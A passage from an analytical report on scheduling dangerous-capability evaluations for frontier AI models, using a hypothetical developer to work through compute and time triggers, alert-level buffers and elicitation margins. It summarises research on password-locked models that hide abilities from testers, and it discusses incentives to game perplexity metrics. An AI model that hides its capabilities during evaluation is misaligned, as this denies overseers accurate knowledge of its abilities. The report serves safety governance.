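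Counting effective compute would help in principle, because a large gain from RL would then count as a large multiple. But the developer has to test the model to measure that gain, and the trigger was supposed to determine when to test. A quick benchmark can give a rough estimate, but the compute rule's reliability then depends on the benchmark's.

The third gap occurs after release. If Harbour publishes five updates that each multiply effective compute by 1.5, effective compute grows by a factor of 7.6 in total. A 4x rule that compares each update with the one before it never triggers a test, because the multiple is always 1.5. If Harbour instead compares each update with the last version that went through the full test, the fourth update triggers one, at 5.1 times. The baseline matters more here than the choice between 4x and 6x, since a 6x rule with the same baseline would still trigger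 a test at the fifth update.

### The rules that developers have published

Nine of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* set an evaluation frequency. The exceptions are those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA. Several companies first defined the frequency as a multiple of effective compute and later moved to looser wording.

| Developer | First rule | Later rule |
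|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | 2025: 4x, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements; 2026: a new policy built around Risk Reports |
| OpenAI | 2023: every 2x in effective compute | 2025: checkpoints that the company chooses |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: every 6x in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: periodic tests, with no fixed multiple |
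| Naver | 2024: every three months, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | The same |
| Microsoft | 2025: during pretraining, after it and before release, then at least every six months | The same |

Anthropic has changed its policy most often. The 4x-or-six-months rule is in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025. Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026 and has since been revised four times, most recently as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. The timing rules are now in a section on Risk Reports, which are Anthropic's assessments of the overall danger from its models and the protections around them. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

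In its recommendations to the industry, Anthropic also suggests that one risk analysis could cover a broad category of models, which saves developers from writing a new one for each release when releases are similar. But Harbour's five updates could then pass as one category, unless the analysis limits how much a new model may differ from those it covers.

OpenAI's 2023 rule also called for tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough, which raw compute would not reveal. The 2025 version lets OpenAI choose the checkpoints itself. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the 2025 version is best treated as provisional. Google DeepMind moved partly towards a dynamic rule in 2025, saying it might test more often or adjust its alert level if progress became too fast for its safety buffer.

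Looser rules have an advantage, because a fixed multiple can force a team to test an uninteresting checkpoint while a more important one waits. But a fixed multiple lets outsiders check whether the team tested on schedule, whereas "periodic" testing could mean almost any interval.

No public source seems to explain why Anthropic chose 4x rather than, say, 3x or 5x. OpenAI and Google made different choices, which suggests that the industry has no common method for deriving the number. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers writing their own policy, leaves a blank here, with a note that developers should justify their trigger points.

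One way to compare multiples of effective compute with months is to assume a pace of progress. To define a doubling in the speed of AI progress, Anthropic gives the example of a company whose compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. At double that speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year.

| Rule | At 9x a year | At 81x a year |
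|---|---|---|
| 2x | A test every 3.8 months | A test every 1.9 months |
| 4x | A test every 7.6 months | A test every 3.8 months |
| 6x | A test every 9.8 months | A test every 4.9 months |
| Three months | A test every 1.7x | A test every 3x |
| Six months | A test every 3x | A test every 9x |

At the slower pace, the six-month limit in Anthropic's 2025 rule comes before the 4x limit, but at the faster pace the 4x limit comes first. If a company tested only every six months at the faster pace, effective compute would grow ninefold between tests. These figures are Anthropic's illustration, not measurements of any company's progress, and they describe growth from one model to the next. Within a single run, compute can quadruple in weeks, so a compute limit will usually trigger tests early in the run, while a time limit matters more in the long final part of the run and after release.

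### What the law requires

Company policies are voluntary, but some laws now include parts of them. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, such policies served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks throughout a model's life. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes, that life begins at the start of the large pretraining run, and later changes by the same developer are part of the same model. Harbour therefore couldn't restart its count by giving each update a new name.

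Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Measure 1.2 of the Code calls for lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points that the developer chooses. These can be based on time, training compute, stages of development, access and tools. The Code expects developers to justify their choice but does not prescribe a compute multiple, so a signatory with a good reason could adopt 4x, 2x or no compute rule.

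Measure 7.6 is firmer and requires developers to update their report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model and the conditions of its use have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe to a model already assessed, or safer. The second exception avoids work on a model that will soon be out of date, although the replacement's release may be delayed.

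METR turned these provisions into a template with concrete triggers. A developer would run a lighter evaluation at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and whenever the model showed new abilities on benchmarks. It would also run one before giving the model new tools, letting more teams use it, or relying on it for important internal work. It would run the full assessment before release, after any material change, and every six months for the most capable models. METR does not claim that the template is the state of the art or that it makes risks acceptable, and gives no evidence on how many dangerous changes these triggers would catch.

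California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, lets developers decide when to test models during training. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses its danger thresholds. The law also requires a report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

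A company that promises a test at every 4x increase in its framework for SB 53, the California law, can therefore break the law by skipping one. This makes precise promises more valuable to the public, but it also gives companies a reason to make vague ones. Anthropic keeps its SB 53 framework in a separate document, so its legally binding rules can differ from those in its voluntary policy.

Both laws do use raw compute to decide whom they cover. The EU presumes that a model belongs in the strictest class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. Compute works better for deciding coverage than for scheduling tests, because coverage only requires separating the largest models from the rest. California includes later fine-tuning and RL in the count, but an RL stage that adds 10% will rarely push a model over the threshold.

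### Perplexity as a measure of progress

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist asked developers to adopt perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common measure to track instead of compute (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). He also published OpenAI's own figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

Log-perplexity is another name for the loss on text that the model did not see in training. If the model predicts the text one token at a time and gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its log-perplexity is −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.99 means that the geometric mean of these probabilities is e^(−0.99), or 37%. The table shows this probability for each log-perplexity value, along with the abilities that OpenAI associates with that value, as listed in the Free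 Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
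| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | New abilities that OpenAI can't yet name |

Pachocki concedes that no one could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity value, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that will appear next. So perplexity can help a developer decide when to run an evaluation, but not which abilities to test for.

He also proposes common limits, set by perplexity together with other measurements. Developers would promise not to exceed each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. For example, they might first need a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported the idea the same day, as Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reported. But Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's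 *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which followed on 30 November, offers a starting point for shared standards.

A shared limit defines where developers should stop, not when they should test. Harbour could still use the same measurement as an evaluation trigger, for instance by starting a test each time its model's log-perplexity fell by 0.02.

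Used this way, perplexity has a clear advantage over raw compute because it reflects gains in training efficiency. If Harbour finds a method that learns twice as much from each operation, its loss falls faster for the same logged compute. In a comment included in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a METR staff member argues that perplexity is a much better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Effective compute should also reflect these gains, but Harbour can read its loss directly and would have to estimate effective compute.

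The main objection to perplexity is that it covers only pretraining. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki lists this among its weaknesses because step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2's perplexity was hardly better than that of GPT-4, which was almost three years older, although OpenAI's models had improved enormously in between. A developer that tested only when perplexity fell would have had little reason to test in those years.

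Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much such a rule would miss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each one. He then used a linear regression to predict a model's score on a broad capability index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress came without any change in perplexity, though this estimate is quite uncertain, with a range of 35 to 75%.

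Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading companies' private models. The study also compares different models over 18 months rather than following a single training run. If companies agreed to cap perplexity, they would probably put more effort into post-training, and the share could grow. Even so, the estimate is a strong reason not to use perplexity as the only trigger.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Models divide text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 1.00. Both have a total loss of 200 on the passage, so they predict it equally well, yet the second appears worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this problem, but companies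 also train on different data and test on different texts. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft's AI chief objected that the companies' scores are not directly comparable.

The shape of OpenAI's curve may also be partly an artefact of the test text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects this because OpenAI measured perplexity on code, and newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov found that web text, code and other material gave much the same result for the open models, which weakens Ord's objection but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models. Harbour can avoid most of these difficulties because it only has to compare its own checkpoints on a fixed set of texts.

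A shared limit would also give companies a reason to make their models' perplexity look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be highly capable even though its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z. Harbour has less reason to cheat on a private trigger, although managers in a hurry might still welcome a measure that postpones a test.

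Finally, the same fall in perplexity can mean different amounts of progress. Even a perfect model could not predict all text, so the loss has an unknown floor above zero. If the floor is 0.50, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes a third of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.65, the same fall removes two thirds. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a trigger of 0.02 that works well at 0.90 may be much too coarse at 0.70.

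### A combination, and what it costs

Harbour can cover most of the gaps by combining the triggers and acting on whichever comes first. It would run a quick check at least daily, recording the loss and the scores on a few automated tasks, and start the full five-day test when any of these conditions applied:

- Effective compute has doubled since the last version that went through the full test.
- Thirty days have passed since the last full test during training, or six months after release.
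- Pretraining or midtraining has ended, or RL has reached its halfway point or its end.
- The quick check suggests that the full score may be close to the alert level.
- Harbour is about to give the model new tools or a new group of users, or a strong new tool has appeared elsewhere.

The quick check may move a full test earlier but never delay one. The doubling and the 30 days are starting values that Harbour would still have to check against its safety buffer.

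Suppose the 120-day run consists of 100 days of pretraining, five of midtraining and 15 of RL, and the new model again passes its predecessor's effective compute on day 12. If the quick check raises no alarm, the full tests start as follows.

| Day | What starts the test |
|---|---|
| 24 | Effective compute is twice that of the last fully tested model |
| 48 | Effective compute has doubled again |
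| 78 | Thirty days have passed |
| 100 | Pretraining has ended |
| 105 | Midtraining has ended |
| 112 | RL is about halfway through |
| 120 | RL has ended |

The longest gap is now 30 days instead of the 90 under the 4x rule, and four of the seven tests fall in the last 20 days, when the training method changes. This schedule takes 35 days of testing work instead of 15. One team could just manage it, because each test would end before the next began, but it would have no time for an extra test if the quick check raised an alarm after day 100. The additional tests also raise the chance of at least one break-in from 3% to 7%, at the 1% risk per test assumed earlier.

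Releases add to the testing work. If Harbour publishes an update every month and each multiplies effective compute by 1.5, every second update passes 2x, so the company needs six full tests a year, or 30 days of work. Under a 4x rule, it would need three tests. Releasing fewer, larger updates would also reduce the number of tests, but each update would be more likely to bring an unexpected change in capability.

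More triggers also give people more to argue about. An outsider can easily confirm that RL has ended or that 30 days have passed, but can't easily confirm that effective compute has grown 1.9 times rather than 2.1. Harbour should settle how it will calculate effective compute before the run starts, and give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for the release date.

If Harbour has only enough staff for four full tests, as in its earlier run, it should keep those on days 48, 105, 112 and 120. That would leave 57 days in the middle of the run with only quick checks. This gap would reduce protection, but dropping the later tests would be worse, because pretraining loss gives some warning of growth before day 100 and there is very little warning during RL.

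## Set the alert level and the interval together

Harbour set its alert level at 40 tasks, 20 below the danger threshold, without checking whether that margin was enough for a test every 15 days. The margin was too small. Suppose the model had scored 39 on day 30 instead of 35. With no alarm, Harbour would have started its next test on day 45 and finished its safeguards on day 55. A model that gains one task a day would have reached 64 by then, past the danger threshold of 60. At that pace, the margin needs to cover 25 days of growth (15 between tests and 10 to respond), so the alert level should be 35. If Harbour allows 30 days between tests, as in its longer run, the alert level should be 20.

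Even these lower figures assume steady growth and a perfect test.

### A formula for the alert level

On some scales, capability grows by a roughly constant factor each month instead of a constant amount. It is then easiest to count in doublings, which means working with logarithms to base 2:

log₂ A = log₂ D − g × (T + R) − J − E − M

A is the alert level and D is the danger threshold. The growth rate g is in doublings per month, and the test interval T and response time R are in months. J, E and M are margins, in doublings. If the terms subtracted from log₂ D total three doublings, the alert level is an eighth of the danger threshold.

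| Term | What it allows for | How a developer can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| g × (T + R), growth | Normal progress between a test that just fails to raise the alarm and the moment when safeguards are ready | Test more often or respond faster |
| J, largest plausible jump | A gain beyond normal progress, for instance from a new training method | Test straight after a change of method |
| E, elicitation margin | Ability that the test does not draw out but an attacker or a later user could | Fine-tune before testing and allow more computation |
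| M, test error | A score that is too low by chance or because of faulty tasks | Use more tasks, including harder ones |

The formula is a synthesis. Most of these allowances appear in company policies and EU rules, but no developer seems to have published a calculation that adds them up.

### Measuring capability in hours of human work

The best-known measure of AI capability that doubles fairly regularly is the 50% time horizon, which METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do programming, machine-learning and hacking tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. It reflects how hard the tasks are for people, not how long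 the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A simple version of the curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness of the curve. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes 80% of 3-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 23% of 40-hour tasks.

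Suppose Harbour's experts set the danger threshold at a 40-hour horizon on hacking tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon might already complete almost a quarter of the 40-hour attacks that worry them. If they consider even a 10% success rate on those attacks too dangerous, they should set the threshold at 4.4 hours instead. The choice of threshold can matter more than any decision about the test schedule.

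Repeated attempts would help an attacker less than the average success rate suggests, because on many tasks a second attempt makes no difference. METR reports that on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From a growth rate to an alert level

Estimates of how fast the horizon grows differ by more than a factor of two. The 2025 paper found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. That estimate is sensitive to the mix of tasks, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks.

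In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements for METR. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new test includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original, and gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. This equals tenfold growth in a year, the rate *METR time horizons now 10x year* had calculated earlier. That article predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL used a large share of training compute, but the November figure shows no slowdown so far.

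Suppose Harbour tests its models every six months and takes one month to respond. It has to allow for seven months of growth.

| The horizon doubles every | Growth in seven months | Alert level for a 40-hour danger threshold | With a twofold elicitation margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.0 times | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| 4 months | 3.4 times | 12 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.8 times | 10 hours | 5.2 hours |
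| 89 days | 5.3 times | 7.6 hours | 3.8 hours |

If the horizon doubles every four months but Harbour tests monthly, Harbour only has to allow for two months of growth. It can then set the alert level at 28 hours, or 14 hours with the elicitation margin.

A month is a tight response time. METR's evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, which would leave Harbour only two or three weeks to put its safeguards in place. The roughly 1,000 runs should in theory finish in about a day, but software failures, faulty tasks and checks for cheating cause much of the delay. Shortening the test by a week helps as much as running tests a week closer together.

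### Trends between models and growth within one run

All these rates compare finished models, so they suit a schedule for releases, but growth within a training run can be much faster. Suppose the horizon of Harbour's model grows from one hour on day 60 of its 120-day run to 12 hours at the end, doubling every 17 days. With 30 days between tests and 10 to respond, Harbour must allow for 2.4 doublings, which requires an alert level of 7.6 hours. Testing every six months would require an equally low level at METR's fastest published rate. If Harbour tested every 15 days, it could raise the alert level to 14 hours.

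Harbour could also set its testing interval by effective compute instead of months. In Anthropic's example, a company's effective compute grows ninefold a year. If the horizon doubles every four months, it nearly doubles each time effective compute doubles. If Harbour still needs a month to respond, its alert level would be about 17 hours if it tests at every 2x increase in effective compute, 9 hours at every 4x increase and 6 hours at every 6x increase.

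There is a good argument for measuring the buffer in effective compute rather than months. Shah and colleagues assume that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase gradually. They do not assume any limit on progress per month, because AI may speed up the research itself. If that happens, a buffer measured in months gives less protection, while one measured in effective compute can still hold. This does not fix the weakness of compute rules during RL.

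### An alert level that the test can read

An alert level is useless if the test can't measure it. METR warned in May 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time, so a 20-hour alert level would have been beyond the test's range. Harbour might have missed the crossing or raised the alarm over a meaningless reading.

Even below 16 hours, the uncertainty can be very large. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show where its ability ended. A lower alert level has the advantage that the test contains plenty of both shorter and longer tasks.

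The November update probably extends the range, but models have also improved. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a work week. That would put it at Harbour's danger threshold, but Harbour's figure is invented and refers to hacking, while METR's covers a mixture of software tasks, so the match does not make Astra dangerous by Harbour's standard. Still, a developer that chose this threshold for its next model would already be too late to use a buffer.

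Past models allow a rough check of the formula. If a developer had set an alert level of 12 hours in January, Opus 4.6 would have reached it in February, seven months before Astra arrived at about 40 hours. The formula also gives seven months, assuming a four-month doubling time. The match is partly luck, because the models came from different companies, METR changed its tasks in between, and the reading for Opus 4.6 could have been wrong by a factor of five.

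### Jumps and test errors

Opus 4.6 also shows how hard it is to choose a value for J, the largest plausible jump. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that the model came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. At a four-month doubling time, the new model's horizon should have reached 7.7 hours. It was 12 hours, 1.6 times as high, or about 0.6 doublings above the trend. A developer could use 0.6 doublings as a starting value for J.

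But the low end of METR's range for Opus 4.6 is also five hours, so there may have been no jump. Lee likewise concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. If Harbour allows fully for both the jump and the test error, it may count the same uncertainty twice.

Suppose that below 16 hours, Harbour's test rarely gives a score less than half the true value, so M is one doubling. Adding J and M gives 1.64 doublings. If the two are independent, they are unlikely to both be at their worst at once, so engineers would usually combine them as √(J² + M²), which gives 1.19 doublings. With six-monthly tests, a four-month doubling time and a twofold elicitation margin, using the square root instead of the sum raises the alert level from 1.9 hours to 2.6. The elicitation margin doesn't belong under the square root, because incomplete elicitation always makes the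 score too low.

Forecasts of the growth rate can also be wrong. Early in 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be around 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed about 40. By Faisal's account, models had reached about 40 hours before the end of November. A developer who bases a buffer on a median forecast should expect growth to exceed that forecast half the time.

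### How large the elicitation margin should be

A twofold elicitation margin simplifies the calculation but may be far too small. With 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million, AISI's hacking estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14, a sevenfold gain, or 2.8 doublings. That estimate is for 80% success, so the gain might differ at 50%.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues reviewed older techniques for improving a finished model, including tools, better prompts, programs that guide the model through several steps, and choosing the best of many answers. For each technique, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain on a benchmark. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Adding such a technique through fine-tuning typically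 cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

For a company whose effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fivefold gain corresponds to about nine months of progress and a twentyfold gain to 16 months. These figures don't translate directly into a margin today, because testers already use many of the techniques and combining them doesn't simply multiply the gains. Harbour's margin only has to cover what its own test leaves out.

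Fine-tuning can reduce that gap. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality examples of correct answers, without the password, often fully restored the hidden ability, and training on one kind of task could restore abilities hidden on others. RL often worked even without example answers, as long as the researchers could score the model's answers.

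The method was less reliable without good examples, which may be unavailable when a model is better at a task than the people testing it. The team had also hidden the abilities on purpose, and an ability hidden in some other way may be harder to recover. If Harbour can fine-tune the model on good examples and its score has levelled off by 50 million tokens, a twofold margin seems defensible. If it uses ordinary prompts and 2.5 million tokens, AISI's result suggests a margin of at least sevenfold, and a sevenfold margin would by itself cut a 12-hour alert level to 1.7 hours.

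### What shorter intervals can't fix

Testing twice as often halves the interval but doesn't change the response time or the three margins. In the table, the horizon doubles every four months and Harbour needs a month to respond. The last column includes the sum of the three margins, which are 0.6 doublings for the jump and one doubling each for elicitation and test error.

| Time between tests | Alert level, allowing only for growth | Alert level with all the margins |
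|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 3 months | 20 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 1 month | 28 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Continuous testing | 34 hours | 5.4 hours |

Even a company that could test continuously would have to act at 5.4 hours. At this growth rate, removing one doubling from any margin raises the alert level as much as shortening the interval by four months. Harbour could therefore raise its alert level to 3.8 hours either by eliminating a twofold elicitation margin or by testing every two months instead of every six. Better elicitation may well be cheaper than running three times as many tests, and it also makes each result more informative.

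The comparison changes during a training run. When the horizon doubles every 17 days, an extra doubling of margin allows only 17 more days between tests, so frequent tests are relatively more valuable. The same is true of the fatigue cracks described earlier, where faster growth shortens the time available for inspection.

### How existing policies treat the buffer

Google DeepMind comes closest to using the growth term. It designs the alert threshold for its "early-warning evaluations" to show when a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. Shah and colleagues add two steps that a formula needs. The developer translates each danger threshold into a measurable score, then prepares safeguards according to a forecast of when the model will reach that threshold. They do not give the growth rate or buffer width an outsider would need to calculate the alert level.

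The EU's Code of Practice covers more of the terms. Its Measure 4.1 requires developers who sign the Code to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible improvements in the model after the assessment (growth and jumps), weaknesses in the assessment, such as incomplete elicitation, and safeguards that might fail or be bypassed. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be.

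The formula has no separate term for failed safeguards. Lowering the alert level can't make a poor safeguard work, but it can give the developer time to find out whether the safeguard is poor. Harbour should therefore include the time it needs to attack and repair its own safeguards in the response time. If this takes another month, its alert level for six-monthly testing falls from 12 hours to 10, before any other margin is applied.

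*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 review that criticised Google for not explaining its buffer, argues that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. It scored twelve companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for analysing and evaluating risk was 17%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored only 39%.

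All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. This weakness affects the buffer, because a company can't calculate the largest "plausible" jump until it decides how unlikely a jump must be to ignore. A company that accepts a 5% chance of passing the danger threshold unprotected can use a much narrower buffer than one that accepts 0.1%.

The review covered only what companies published, so a company may have calculated its buffer carefully and kept the calculation private. Even then, outsiders could not tell whether the buffer was a guess.

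### The case against a wide buffer

With every margin included, Harbour's alert level for six-monthly tests is 1.9 hours, or 115 minutes. METR's 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of about 137 minutes. An alarm set at 115 minutes would have gone off for GPT-5 and for nearly every leading model since. Staff would soon ignore it, and managers would want to raise the level. How many false alarms a team can tolerate also depends on how accurate the test is.

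Starting safeguards early also has drawbacks. If none of the margins turns out to be necessary, 2.6 doublings of margin will make Harbour's safeguards start more than ten months earlier than needed. Meanwhile, customers who defend hospital networks might lose access to a model that could have helped them, and Harbour's own researchers would work more slowly under tighter security.

Some critics also think that METR's scale greatly overstates what models can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal company data to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times shorter than the lengths people infer from benchmark trends. Real work is messier than a benchmark, and METR found that agents do worse on messy tasks. It also found that they do worse when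 people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. Newsroom America reports that, in the November update, METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful.

Naam's evidence is a better reason to correct the danger threshold than to change the buffer. If an attack that takes a person 40 hours would require a benchmark horizon of 400 hours, Harbour should raise the threshold to 400 hours. It would still need a buffer below that level to allow for growth.

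Growth on real tasks may not be much slower either. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of its agents rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon barely rises, from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude because there are only two data points for each month, but they could explain why Naam sees slow progress at 80% while other people see fast progress at 50%.

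The 50% figure is usually more relevant for a danger threshold, because an attacker may need only one success, while a company wants an agent that almost always succeeds. Hacking is also closer to a benchmark than most office work is, because the attacker can tell whether a break-in has worked.

The objections about alarms and costs are harder to answer, but a wide buffer doesn't require every safeguard to start at once. At 1.9 hours, Harbour could test more thoroughly and begin work on its safeguards, and save the expensive restrictions for a higher level. It can also compare the cost of acting early with the damage this might prevent. At a four-month doubling time, each extra doubling of buffer brings the safeguards forward by four months. If four months of early restrictions cost 20 million dollars and a successful attack would cause 10 billion dollars of damage, the extra doubling is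 worth its cost if it reduces the chance of such an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. Any estimate of that chance will be rough, but a developer who rejects the wider buffer is implicitly making one too.

Shrinking the largest margin is often better than arguing over the total. If Harbour improves its test enough to cut the elicitation margin and the allowance for error from one doubling to half a doubling each, its alert level doubles to 3.8 hours.

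### Fixed and re-estimated buffers

A developer can calculate the buffer once or update it after each test, but a fixed buffer becomes too small when growth speeds up. Suppose Harbour chose a 20-hour alert level because horizons used to double every seven months, and its model scores 19 hours. If the doubling time has fallen to four months, the model will reach 64 hours by the time the safeguards triggered by the next six-monthly test are ready.

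There is some evidence of such a change at one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast possible. If a four-month doubling time shortened by those factors, the alert level for six-monthly tests would fall from 12 hours to 8.3 at 1.3 times the pace, 3.5 at twice the pace and 1.1 at three times the pace.

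METR measured this acceleration on an index of benchmark scores, so it may not carry over to time horizons. The index might also exaggerate real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. A developer that takes its growth rate from public models may be using an outdated rate.

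With a re-estimated buffer, the last score determines the date of the next test. If that score is s, solving the formula for the interval gives T = (log₂(D/s) − J − E − M) / g − R. The table uses a danger threshold of 40 hours, a response time of one month and, for simplicity, only a twofold elicitation margin.

| Horizon at the last test | Next test if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Next test if it doubles every 89 days |
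|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | After 7 months | After almost 5 months |
| 12 hours | After 2 months | After 5 weeks |
| 16 hours | After 9 days | Too late to wait, so act now |

The same calculation then gives both the alert level and the test schedule. Harbour has to act once the formula gives an interval shorter than its team can manage. If the team needs at least a month between tests, the alert level is 14 hours at the four-month rate, which matches the earlier figure for monthly tests.

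Re-estimating the growth rate can also go badly wrong, because two noisy scores give a very noisy rate. Suppose the true horizon doubles every four months, so it grows by a factor of 2.8 between two tests six months apart. If the earlier score is 1.5 times too high and the later one 1.5 times too low, the apparent doubling time is 18 months. If the errors go the other way, it is just over two months. A company that believed the 18-month figure would test less often just as its model approached the threshold.

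When a formula has several adjustable terms, people at a company can also argue for changing any of them. The December 2025 review found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. A manager who wants to release a model could ask for a smaller jump allowance, and the change would look like a technical adjustment.

Harbour can get most of the benefit of both by fixing a maximum alert level and a maximum interval in advance, say 12 hours and six months, and letting new estimates only lower them. In the first row of the table, it would then test after six months instead of seven. A single sign of faster growth is enough to bring the next test forward, but Harbour should require several consistent tests and a published reason before it relaxes either limit.

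## Design tests that catch the crossing and limit false alarms

An alert level of 12 hours protects Harbour only if its tests can detect when a model has reached that level. Harbour could miss the crossing if it has too few tests of the right difficulty, or if the model scores low by chance. Testing more often makes a miss less likely, but each extra test could also cause a false alarm by chance.

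### Where to put the tests

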